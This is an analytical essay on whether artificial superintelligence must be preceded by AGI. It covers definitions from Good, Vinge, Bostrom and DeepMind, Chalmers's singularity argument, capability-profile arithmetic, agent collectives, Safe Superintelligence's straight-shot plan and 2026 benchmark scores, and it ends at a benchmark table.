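# Must Superintelligence Come After AGI? The Order of Steps and the Case for Quantum Computing and Other Routes

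## What AGI, superintelligence and quantum computing mean

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive fields. The usual forecast has three steps. The first is narrow AI, which works in one field or a few, sometimes better than any human. A chess program is the standard example. The second is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs at about the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. The third is superintelligence, and in many versions of the forecast AGI does much of the work of building it.

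It is unclear how much of this order is necessary and how much is merely assumed. Writers have proposed other routes to superhuman intelligence, including improved human brains, networks of people and machines, and quantum computers, which process information using quantum physics. Whether any of these could skip or shorten a step depends a good deal on how the terms are defined, and the definitions have changed since the 1960s.

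### How the sequence took shape

The idea of a machine more intelligent than any human is older than the three steps. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

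Good's argument starts with a machine that already outdoes everybody, so it has no AGI step. He expected people to design that first machine once they understood more about the human brain or human thought.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge listed four ways science might produce greater-than-human intelligence: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Only the first includes a human-level machine as a step. Vinge had little doubt that if people could create such a machine, they could build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards. The other three routes start from humans, and he thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely the easier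 way because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in us. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its standard definition of superintelligence. In *FAQ* (1998), he defined it as an intellect far better than the best human brains in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He left the implementation open, so a superintelligence could run on a digital computer, a network of computers, or a human brain with extra circuitry. But his *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) is mostly about AI, and there he used the modern sequence, asking how quickly superintelligence would follow human-level AI. A contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) described the fastest form of this sequence, in which a "seed AI"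 rewrites itself into smarter and smarter versions within weeks or hours.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* kept the definition almost unchanged and distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which Grabowska and Gunia (2024) summarise in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, it is strongest on tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter, so it can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot.

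These forms relate differently to AGI. A speed superintelligence is roughly an AGI that runs faster, so slowing it down would leave a human-level mind. A collective superintelligence could consist of people, or of people and narrow tools, without any AGI. What has to come first, if anything, is an open question only for the quality form.

Bostrom also claimed that a superintelligence of any one form could in time develop the technology to create the other two. If so, it would matter little which came first. Wilks (2019) called this an odd conclusion in a Gresham College lecture, using vastly speeded-up intelligence as his example. Vinge had raised a similar doubt years before Bostrom's book. He called fast thinking alone "weak superhumanity" and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after living through a thousand years of a dog's life. The analogy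 is only suggestive, because a fast human mind, unlike a dog's, could do science, but it gives a reason not to assume that speed alone would improve the quality of thought.

### The definitions now in use

Bostrom's definition gives no way to tell how far along a given system is. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to provide one in *Position*, the paper that proposes "Levels of AGI". They sort systems by performance and generality. Performance, or depth, is how well a system does a task compared with humans. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which it reaches that performance. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. The examples below are from the paper and reflect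 the systems of 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and other voice assistants | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
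| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structure), Stockfish (chess) | None yet; this cell is "Artificial Superintelligence" |

A general system's level depends on the minimum performance it reaches on most tasks, so it may perform far better on some of them. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" best matches most earlier ideas of AGI.

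In 2023 the narrow column had entries at every level, while the general column had only one, at the bottom. Evidently a system can reach a high level of performance without being general. The table classifies systems, though it is easy to misread as a history in which they climb the general column one level at a time. Nothing in it requires anyone to finish a Level 2 general system before building one at Level 5, and Morris and colleagues say that the rate of progress between levels may be nonlinear.

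The scheme is vague in places. Morris and colleagues offer no benchmark and do not say which tasks make up "most cognitive tasks" or what share of them a system must pass, though they guess that the share is very high and probably below 100%. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, still points to a lack of empirical grounding and proposes a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities as a first remedy. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme treats generality as a yes-or-no property, and they propose five levels of it instead. I agree with them if the question is how a system gets from narrow to general, because a two-column table has no place for intermediate cases.

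Authors also set different bars for "human level". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects competing definitions of AGI, one of which requires an AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. By that definition, AGI and superintelligence are nearly the same, so there is hardly a step between them to skip.

A second DeepMind paper, published in June 2026 and revised since, defines both AGI and superintelligence. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use AGI for a system at median human level on most cognitive tasks, which they equate with Morris's "Competent AGI". The two definitions match only loosely, because Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the skill in question, so only literate, fluent speakers count for English writing. For a skill few people have, such as reading an X-ray,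 the median practitioner is a much higher bar than the median human. Genewein and colleagues add that the first AGI will already be superhuman on many tasks, because today's models are.

Their bar for ASI, artificial superintelligence, is much higher than the top cell of the table. A Level 5 general system outperforms every individual human, while an ASI in the newer sense outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology and cultural artifacts of 2010. That is hundreds of thousands of person-years, about the effort of a research field or a large corporation. An ASI would reliably beat such a group in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

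The definition limits humans to 2010 technology because people can do more with better tools, so "better than humans" would otherwise become a harder standard as technology improved. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI on any task by building an ASI and asking it. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system an ASI once a large group of humans could add nothing to its performance. They dropped the idea, partly because that standard might be even harder to meet.

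The gap between the two bars is wide. A system that matched experts in every field but surpassed them in none would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, as the paper concedes, since no single person is an expert in everything. Anyone who predicts how long the step from AGI to superintelligence will take should therefore say which form of superintelligence they mean.

### Intelligence as a single number

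Genewein and colleagues can afford loose thresholds because they have a formal measure in the background. It comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who start from an informal idea, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything observed and done so far and chooses the next action. An environment, $\mu$, is anything that responds to actions with observations and rewards, such as a coin-guessing game or a chess opponent. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits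 of the shortest program that describes it. The environment's weight, $2^{-K(\mu)}$, halves with each extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit description. The sum of the weighted expected rewards, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played world-class chess, scores very low on this measure. It earns a high reward in chess, but that single environment carries little weight, and it does poorly in nearly all others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple learning agent that records which actions earned a reward after each observation. That agent picks the action with the best record nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected future reward, though no computer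 can run it exactly.

The formula thus gives every agent a score between 0 and 1 without referring to humans. These scores form a continuum, and the formula doesn't specify where a machine becomes an AGI or an ASI, so people have to draw those lines themselves. The continuum also doesn't imply that lower-scoring machines must arrive before higher-scoring ones.

The measure has known weaknesses. Nobody can compute $K$, only approximate it, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that the definition is therefore unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The score also depends on the reference machine, the computer used to define program lengths. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the machine shifts $K$ by at most a constant, but because that constant is in an exponent, a shift of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. *Universal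 Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of machine "highly nontrivial". A single number also cannot show a capability profile, which is the system's level in each field measured against humans. Two systems with equal scores could be strong in entirely different fields. Genewein and colleagues accept this and say that they do not use the score literally.

### What a quantum computer does

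Bostrom connected superintelligence with quantum technology as early as 1998, according to Grabowska and Gunia, and several later writers have expected quantum computers to help bring about an intelligence explosion. Quantum computing is appealing partly because engineers are nearing the limit of how small they can make transistors.

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, is a physical system, such as a single ion or a tiny superconducting circuit, that has two basis states and can be in a superposition of both. Two numbers called amplitudes describe how much of each state the superposition contains. A group of qubits has one amplitude for every possible string of 0s and 1s, so 50 qubits have about a million billion amplitudes.

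Measurement returns only one string, chosen at random with a probability equal to the squared magnitude of its amplitude, and destroys the superposition.

A quantum program can act on a superposition of all candidate answers, but measuring that superposition right away would return one candidate at random, which is no better than guessing. So, contrary to popular belief, a quantum computer can't try all answers at once and read off the best. Quantum algorithms rely on interference. Amplitudes can be negative or, more generally, complex numbers, so different paths to the same string can reinforce or cancel each other, as waves do. A quantum algorithm is a sequence of operations that makes wrong answers mostly cancel and right ones add up before the measurement. Researchers know how to do this with a large gain for only some problems, mostly ones with a special mathematical structure.

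Qubits are also fragile. Stray heat, radiation or imprecise control disturbs their amplitudes, and the errors accumulate over a long computation. Engineers can correct these errors by encoding one reliable logical qubit in many error-prone physical ones and repeatedly checking them for errors without revealing the encoded data. Error correction works only if the physical error rate is below a threshold, and it multiplies the number of qubits a useful machine needs.

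### Three questions in one

The claim that superintelligence must pass through AGI can mean three things.

The claim that superintelligence must come after AGI can be read as a claim about inclusion, meaning that any superintelligence also counts as an AGI. Definitions, not experiments, determine whether this is true. It is true under DeepMind's definitions, because a system that beats large expert groups on virtually all tasks also beats the median human on most of them. Under Bostrom's 1998 wording, a superintelligence would still be general but need not be artificial, since a human brain with extra circuitry would qualify.

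The claim that superintelligence comes after AGI can also be about time, meaning that a system at roughly human level has to exist before a superintelligence does. This doesn't follow from the fact that a superintelligence would include the abilities of an AGI. A forty-storey tower contains ten storeys, but people can build one without first building a ten-storey tower. The builders still pass the tenth storey on the way up, and a system might similarly spend a week at human level during training. It is unclear whether that half-trained system should count as the AGI that came first.

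The claim that superintelligence must come after AGI can also mean that an AGI has to do the research that produces it. Someone can accept that AGI will come first and still reject this, because human researchers with narrow tools might do the work without the AGI's help. In Good's account, humans design the first ultraintelligent machine. Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to ASI (more scale, new paradigms, collectives of agents and recursive improvement), and only recursive improvement has AI doing the research by definition.

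## Conceptual arguments: does superintelligence have to come after AGI?

The simplest case for the usual order takes the definitions and adds one assumption about how progress happens.

1. Any superintelligence also clears the bar for AGI.
2. Machine ability rises without jumps, from below the AGI bar to above the superintelligence bar.
3. So before the first superintelligence there is a system that clears the lower bar and misses the higher one.

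Line 1 is true by definition. Line 2 is a claim about the world, and it is where the argument can fail.

### What a jump would do

Line 2 is more plausible for a single system in training than for the series of systems that laboratories finish. Training changes a model in many small steps, so its ability mostly rises gradually. Finished models arrive months apart, and each may use more computing power and new methods. If a laboratory's latest model falls short of the AGI bar and its next one finishes above both bars, Line 1 is still true, because the new system can do whatever an AGI can. Line 3 is false if it means a finished AGI, and true only in the sense that the new model was between the bars for a while during training.

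Whether that is enough depends on why the order matters. Some people want AGI to come first so that they can study it before anything stronger exists. A checkpoint, which is a saved intermediate state of a model, helps them only if somebody tests it. A laboratory that tests its checkpoints could also stop the run at one of them, and it would then have an AGI. So whether a laboratory jumps past AGI depends partly on how often it tests its checkpoints.

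DeepMind's AlphaZero is a partial precedent from board games. It learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and it reached superhuman play without any change to its basic design. It must have played like an average club member at some point in training, but nobody had to build an average player as a separate stage. The rules of a game score every match automatically, though, and Genewein and colleagues point out that nobody has an equally fast and dense signal for general intelligence above human level. They call this the Evaluation Problem and think it could stall progress. A general system may therefore be less able than AlphaZero to improve a long way without human help.

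The inclusion argument can't rule out a jump from below AGI to superintelligence, but a jump is also less plausible the further apart the two bars are. Under a looser definition, a single run would have to go from slightly below the median person to slightly above every individual. Under the stricter DeepMind definition, it would have to end above tens of thousands of coordinated experts. Past experience gives only weak support for leaps of that size. Genewein and colleagues note that recent analyses suggest at least some apparently sudden gains in language models were artifacts of the metric. A test that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer can show a leap where the underlying skill grew steadily.

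### Chalmers's argument from AI to AI++

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out the three-step forecast as a formal argument. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises.

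1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He also adds "absent defeaters" to every premise. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to proceed.

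The premises imply that AI is enough to lead to superintelligence, but not that superintelligence requires it, so they don't prove that AGI must come first. Someone could accept all three and still expect superintelligence to arrive earlier by another route. Chalmers mentions enhanced brains as a path to greater-than-human intelligence that doesn't start from AI. His definitions also allow AI to skip the human-level stage. Because he defines "AI" as human level or greater, a first AI that is already smarter than everybody would satisfy premises 1 and 2 together.

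The argument is still relevant to the order because it gives a reason to think that progress would not stop at AGI. For premise 2, Chalmers relies on an extendible method, "a method that can easily be improved, yielding more intelligent systems". If an extendible method produces the first AI, people will soon be able to extend it, and extending it will yield AI+. Both consequences follow from the definition, so the doubt is about whether the method will be extendible.

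Not every method of creating human-level intelligence can be extended to create greater intelligence. People already create human-level intelligence by having children, but nobody knows how to reliably produce geniuses that way. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because copying an ordinary brain more faithfully doesn't make it more intelligent. Direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising, since developers can usually improve a program, a learning algorithm or a selection process after it first works. Chalmers adds that if a method that can't be extended did produce the first AI, that AI would probably help people find one that can.

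An opponent could reply that perhaps nothing can be much more intelligent than humans, or that perhaps humans can't create anything more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers finds neither idea very plausible. That was fair in 2010, when there seemed to be no reason for either limit to fall at the human level. There is now a possible reason for the second limit, because today's models learn mainly from human text and might plateau near the level of the people who wrote it.

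Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier. They illustrate it with a model trained on as much data as a modern one, but whose data includes only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. If they are right, the current method produces human-level systems and then stops being extendible in Chalmers's sense. But they present the barrier as a hypothesis and suggest that systems learning from raw data and their own experiments might overcome it. A barrier at human level would also be awkward evidence for the view that AGI is a necessary step, because it would make AGI more likely to arrive first but superintelligence less likely to follow from it.

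Premise 3 depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Without it, the gains can shrink until progress levels off. In his example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains compound to a limit of about 21% above the starting point, far less than the gap between a mouse and a human. Chalmers replies that small differences in ability can have large effects on design. He suggests that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important.

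He also considers the worry that small improvements might lead to a local peak, where every small change makes the system worse. He answers that designers can see a favourable region of possible designs some distance away and leap to it, rather than moving only in small steps. This reply defends the rise to superintelligence, but it weakens the claim that some system must exist at each level of intelligence along the way, because a designer who can make such leaps can also skip human level.

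### An uneven profile

Chalmers assumes for most of this argument that a single number measures intelligence. If we use a capability profile instead, machines reach human level in different fields at different times. By the time a system reaches human level in its weakest field, it may be far above humans in the others.

In a made-up example, a system works in five fields, and human level is 1 in each. Its levels today are 3.0, 2.5, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.6, and all of them double every year. The weakest field reaches 1 after about nine months. By then the levels are 5.0, 4.2, 2.5, 1.3 and 1.0, so the first system to reach human level in every field is already at five times human level in its best one. If superintelligence means a level of 2 in every field, it arrives one year later.

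The general rule is short. Let $L_i$ be today's level in field $i$ and $d_i$ the time it takes to double. The system clears a bar $B$ in every field after

$$T(B) = \max_i \; d_i \log_2 \frac{B}{L_i}$$

The formula uses the maximum because a system meets a bar only when its last field does. If every field has the same doubling time $d$, the wait between an AGI bar $A$ and a superintelligence bar $S$ is $d \log_2(S/A)$. This wait doesn't depend on today's levels, so under equal growth it is the same for a lopsided system as for a balanced one. Changing the bars or the growth rates changes the wait considerably.

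| Assumption changed | AGI after | Superintelligence after | Wait between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 21 months | 12 months |
| Superintelligence means 100 in every field | 9 months | 89 months | 80 months |
| AGI means 1 in four fields of five | 4 months | 21 months | 17 months |
| Superintelligence means 2 in three fields of five | 9 months | 5 months | Superintelligence comes 4 months earlier |
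| The weakest field doubles only every three years | 27 months | 63 months | 36 months |
| The weakest field stays at 0.6 for two years, then leaps to 2.4 | 24 months | 24 months | None |

In the fourth row the order reverses, because the definition of superintelligence allows weaknesses that the definition of AGI does not. Three fields of five is certainly not "virtually all", but the same mismatch exists in the literature. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, describe AGI as a system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform. Genewein and colleagues require only that an ASI win on virtually all tasks. A system that outdid whole research fields but kept failing at some everyday task would be a superintelligence by the second definition but not yet an AGI by the first. Both papers come from Google DeepMind. The reversal disappears when both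 terms are used as either paper uses them, so it is mostly a reason not to mix definitions.

The last row matters more. After two years the other four fields stand at 12, 10, 6 and 3.2, but one weak field still keeps the system from being an AGI. When that field improves fourfold, the system meets the thresholds for both AGI and superintelligence at once. A fourfold leap in one field is far more plausible than a leap of the whole system from below human level to far above it.

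There is some reason to think that weaknesses could follow this pattern. Genewein and colleagues report a relatively broad consensus that today's training recipe lacks ingredients an AGI needs, such as continual learning (the ability to keep learning after training ends). A single missing ingredient might be holding back several fields, which would then improve together once it was added. Or partial fixes might improve the weak fields slowly, as in the fifth row, where AGI arrives three years before superintelligence. The arithmetic doesn't show which case is right. We would need profiles measured over time to find out.

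The scale is also artificial. Nobody knows what it would mean to be twice as good as a human at judgement, and Chalmers warns that rescaling a measure of intelligence can make an argument succeed or fail. Whether ability doubles smoothly depends on the scale, but the order in which a system passes two thresholds doesn't, as long as the thresholds are rescaled too.

### A specialist that builds its successor

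The discussion so far has been about the stages a system passes through as it becomes superintelligent. But a different system could build the superintelligence, and the builder need not resemble what it builds. This suggests a route that avoids AGI altogether.

1. AI research draws on a limited set of skills.
2. A machine can be far above humans in a limited set of skills and poor at everything else.
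3. So a machine could be a superhuman AI researcher without being an AGI.
4. Such a machine could design a superintelligence.

Chalmers allows that, in principle, the recursive path "need not start at the human level", because a less intelligent system that could improve itself or design better ones would set off the same process. He also restates the whole argument without the word "intelligence", which shows what the specialist route needs.

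Let $G$ be some capacity, such as programming ability, and let $G'(x)$ be the highest level of $G$ in any system that $x$ can create. Chalmers calls $G$ self-amplifying if people can create a system with more $G$ than they have themselves and if, among the systems that follow, more $G$ always brings at least proportionately more $G'$. If the first machine exceeds its human makers by a factor $\delta$, it can build a machine that exceeds its own level by at least the same factor. After $n$ generations, $G$ is at least $\delta^n$ times the human level. With a 10% gain per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations.

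Now let $H$ be a capacity that people care about for its own sake, such as skill in medicine. Growth in $G$ matters to $H$ only if the two are connected, but the connection can be indirect. Machines with high $G$ need not be good doctors themselves, as long as they get better at creating systems that are. The specialist route requires this kind of indirect connection, in which a narrow machine builds a general system.

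Chalmers says humans are still the clearest example of a system that can amplify intelligence, and it is not obvious that less intelligent systems can do so. His theoretical example of one that could is the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself, which nobody had implemented when Chalmers wrote. Evolution produced human intelligence from much less intelligent animals, but it is a looser example because no one system designed another.

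The main objection is that AI research already needs broad ability. A researcher has to choose problems, read papers, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide what counts as a good answer. Chalmers partly anticipates this when he grants that a runaway increase in programming ability might not bring gains in solving scientific or social problems. Discussing systems with deliberately limited abilities, he also says it may turn out that "the best path to intelligence is through general intelligence". The Evaluation Problem supports the same objection. To improve a system's legal advice, something has to distinguish good advice from bad, and a specialist in AI research can't do that alone.

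But human AI researchers can't do it alone either. Few of them could practise law or medicine, and the people who built AlphaGo could not beat it at Go. They use general learning methods and rely on training data, expert ratings or the rules of a game for the knowledge they lack. A machine specialist could do the same if people kept supplying the data and the ratings. So the objection shows that the builder needs access to broad ability, but not that it must have that ability itself.

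The case for the specialist route also depends on how much of the work the machine does. A system that only writes and tests code could be quite narrow. One that ran a whole research programme without people would have to plan, argue, manage and learn new skills, and might well reach human level on most cognitive tasks, the usual standard for AGI. The specialist route is therefore more convincing if humans remain involved than if a narrow machine has to work alone. Genewein and colleagues accept the modest version, that even systems less capable than AGI may help speed up AI research.

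The definitions also pose a problem for the view that AGI must come first. If AGI means median human ability, then an AGI with a median person's skill at AI research couldn't build a superintelligence, because the median person can't do AI research at all. It would need to be much better than that in the relevant fields. Median general ability doesn't guarantee this research skill and isn't clearly required for it.

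### Groups of systems

Breadth could also come from combining many systems. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed such a model, Comprehensive AI Services, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Tomašev and colleagues summarise its main claim as being that superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from coordinating modular, task-specific services than from a single monolithic agent. On this view, nobody has to build a general agent to get general capabilities.

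Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to AGI. In what they call patchwork AGI, general ability first appears in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI. Their example is a financial analysis that a group of agents can produce but no member could produce alone. Agent A receives the request and asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income from the filings, Agent D runs code to find trends, and Agent A combines the results into a report.

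They expect economics to push in this direction. A frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents and for software that routes work among them. Standard protocols that let agents find and call each other would make connecting them cheaper. If connecting them stays expensive, the network remains sparse and general ability comes later or not at all.

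Patchwork AGI allows for skipping the AGI step, even though it sounds like an argument for the usual order with a different kind of AGI in the middle. Suppose that a group is as good in each field as its best member, and that five specialists are each at level 3.0 in their own field and 0.2 in the other four. None of them is close to being an AGI. Any four together are not an AGI either, because the group is only at 0.2 in the remaining field. Adding the fifth brings the group to 3.0 in every field, so it passes both bars of the earlier example at once.

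The supposition is generous, because many tasks don't belong to a single field and need several abilities in close combination. The group also needs a way to split the work, choose the right specialist and notice when the pieces don't fit, which may require the breadth that the specialists lack. Tomašev and colleagues consider both a central orchestrator and networks without one, in which agents borrow or buy skills from each other, but neither arrangement removes the difficulty. A group of narrow experts could replace an AGI to the extent that its problems can be divided into narrow tasks, and it is unclear how much human intellectual work can be divided this way.

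Tomašev and colleagues think the change could be gradual, as skills accumulate, or sudden, if someone introduces a much better orchestrator. A theoretical paper, *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), makes the sudden case more precise by treating the formation of complementary roles, such as planner and executor, as a transition between two states of a population of agents. On the distributional hypothesis, an operator could carry a group across that transition by improving routing, protocols and the noise in the channels, without changing any agent. Tests of individual agents would miss the transition. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching groups instead, for networks that routinely solve tasks in many fields that no member can solve alone. Under that test, the first AGI could exist for some time before anyone recognised it.

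People might belong to such a network too. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this could make the claim trivial, since almost any group that includes a human is generally intelligent. They propose that the group still counts as a patchwork AGI or ASI, in a weaker sense, if the agents choose the goals and coordinate the work while people only carry out narrow expert or physical tasks.

Genewein and colleagues instead start with agents that are already AGIs. Groups of these agents are one of their four pathways to ASI. The pathways can run in parallel, and progress on one may speed up another. Each has its own main uncertainty: how scale turns into ability, what a new paradigm would look like, how collective ability emerges, and whether recursive improvement would explode or taper off.

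All four pathways begin at AGI because the paper is about what happens after AGI, so the list isn't evidence that superintelligence requires AGI. Larger training runs or new paradigms could also take a system from below the AGI threshold to far above it, and Drexler's AI services are a collective with no AGI members.

AGI is still important in the paper's argument about copies. If individual systems never get past human level but computing power and efficiency keep growing, developers could run millions of AGIs, each perhaps much faster than a person. Software can be copied perfectly, including its memories, so one trained expert can become a thousand at once. The copies could share what they learn at high bandwidth, and a single coordinator could communicate with all of them, which would remove many layers of management that slow down human organisations. Genewein and colleagues find it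 hard to argue that such a leap would not be the step from AGI to ASI, even if each system were still at human level.

This is the best argument for AGI as a sufficient last step, because it needs no further discovery about intelligence. But the copies would have to be experts, at least in the fields that matter, because a million people of median ability in physics could not do the work of a physics department. The copies might also share blind spots. Genewein and colleagues say that groups of humans benefit from diversity as well as from parallel work, and that it is an open question how much near-identical language models can gain from working together. They add that much of the current gain from AI groups comes from parallel work, and that the specialisation in these groups is often superficial. If so, copies would be strongest on problems that divide into many similar parts, and might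 add little to a problem that depends on one idea none of them can have.

### Aiming straight for superintelligence

Some of the public debate treats the order as a strategic choice for developers. Best of AI's *Attaining AI Superintelligence Straight On Rather Via Intermediary Stepping-Stones* (2025), a summary of a Forbes column, contrasts "traditionalists" with "upstarts". Traditionalists want AGI first because it would give people time to prepare and to learn about control. Upstarts think that aiming directly at superintelligence may be more efficient. In recommending AGI first, traditionalists assume that a direct route might be possible, because they wouldn't need to recommend AGI first if it were unavoidable.

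One company aims directly at superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, previously chief scientist at OpenAI, announced Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross in June 2024 (Fortune, 2024). The company describes itself on its website as "the world's first straight-shot SSI lab" and gives a safe superintelligence as its one goal and one product. The founders write that this focus spares them product cycles and keeps short-term commercial pressure from disturbing their work on safety and capabilities.

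The statement doesn't mention AGI. It commits the company to releasing no intermediate product, but its models could still pass through intermediate levels in the laboratory. The company also plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, which seems to imply gradual progress with checks along the way. So the straight shot skips the release of an AGI but leaves open whether the company would build one. This matters outside the company because developers could study an AGI kept in the laboratory, but the public and governments would get no warning or experience from it.

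Even the plan to skip releases has become less clear. Sutskever discussed the straight shot in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which includes a chapter on how the company's model "will learn from deployment". According to The AI Corner's *Ilya Sutskever’s New Playbook for AGI*, a summary of the interview, he expects AGI to begin as an extremely fast learner that knows relatively little and becomes superintelligent by doing jobs in the world. Such a system would have to be in use before it was superintelligent. It would also pass human level separately in each job it learned, as in the uneven profile above. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that the company, which had by then raised $7 billion, might soon unveil its first product.

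## Observed AI systems: which abilities became superhuman first

Machines were superhuman in single fields long before any machine was general. The best-known cases come from board games and biology, and none of those systems became an AGI.

### Superhuman in one field

IBM's Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997. It examined around 200 million positions a second and rated them by criteria that engineers and grandmasters had worked out. Those criteria applied only to chess, so faster chips would have made it better at chess but not at anything else.

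DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. It learned most of its judgement, first by imitating moves from expert games and then by playing against itself. Its successor AlphaZero needed no human games and used a more general method, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go.

AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chain of amino acids. In 2020 it came far ahead of all rivals in CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. It learned from structures that biologists had collected over decades. It takes in sequences and returns coordinates, so it can't answer questions on other subjects.

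None of these systems became general, because improving at their task never required skills outside it. A Go program, for example, can keep improving without learning to read. General systems came from a different line of work, language models, which learn by predicting text on nearly every subject people write about. These models were broad but mediocre at first and became strong in particular fields later.

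Developers then combined the two lines of work. They now train language models by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check, much as AlphaZero learned from winning and losing games. They also put language models inside automated searches, which Genewein and colleagues credit with faster matrix-multiplication algorithms and improved chip circuits. So narrow AI came before general AI, but developers built the general systems using methods from the narrow ones, not by extending any narrow system.

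### The uneven profile of 2026

Frontier models, the most capable general models of their time, are now strongest in mathematics and software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a collection of research-level problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Probably no single mathematician could match the FrontierMath score, because the problems come from many branches of mathematics.

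Models have also produced results outside benchmarks. Genewein and colleagues' list for 2026 includes a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Some of the listed results are only "candidate" results, but a person of median ability could not do any of this work.

ARC-AGI-3 instead tests the ability to work out an unfamiliar situation. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two top scores for Astra, 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

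With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so Astra can reuse earlier work. The gap between the two setups depends on the effort setting, which controls how much Astra reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
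| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

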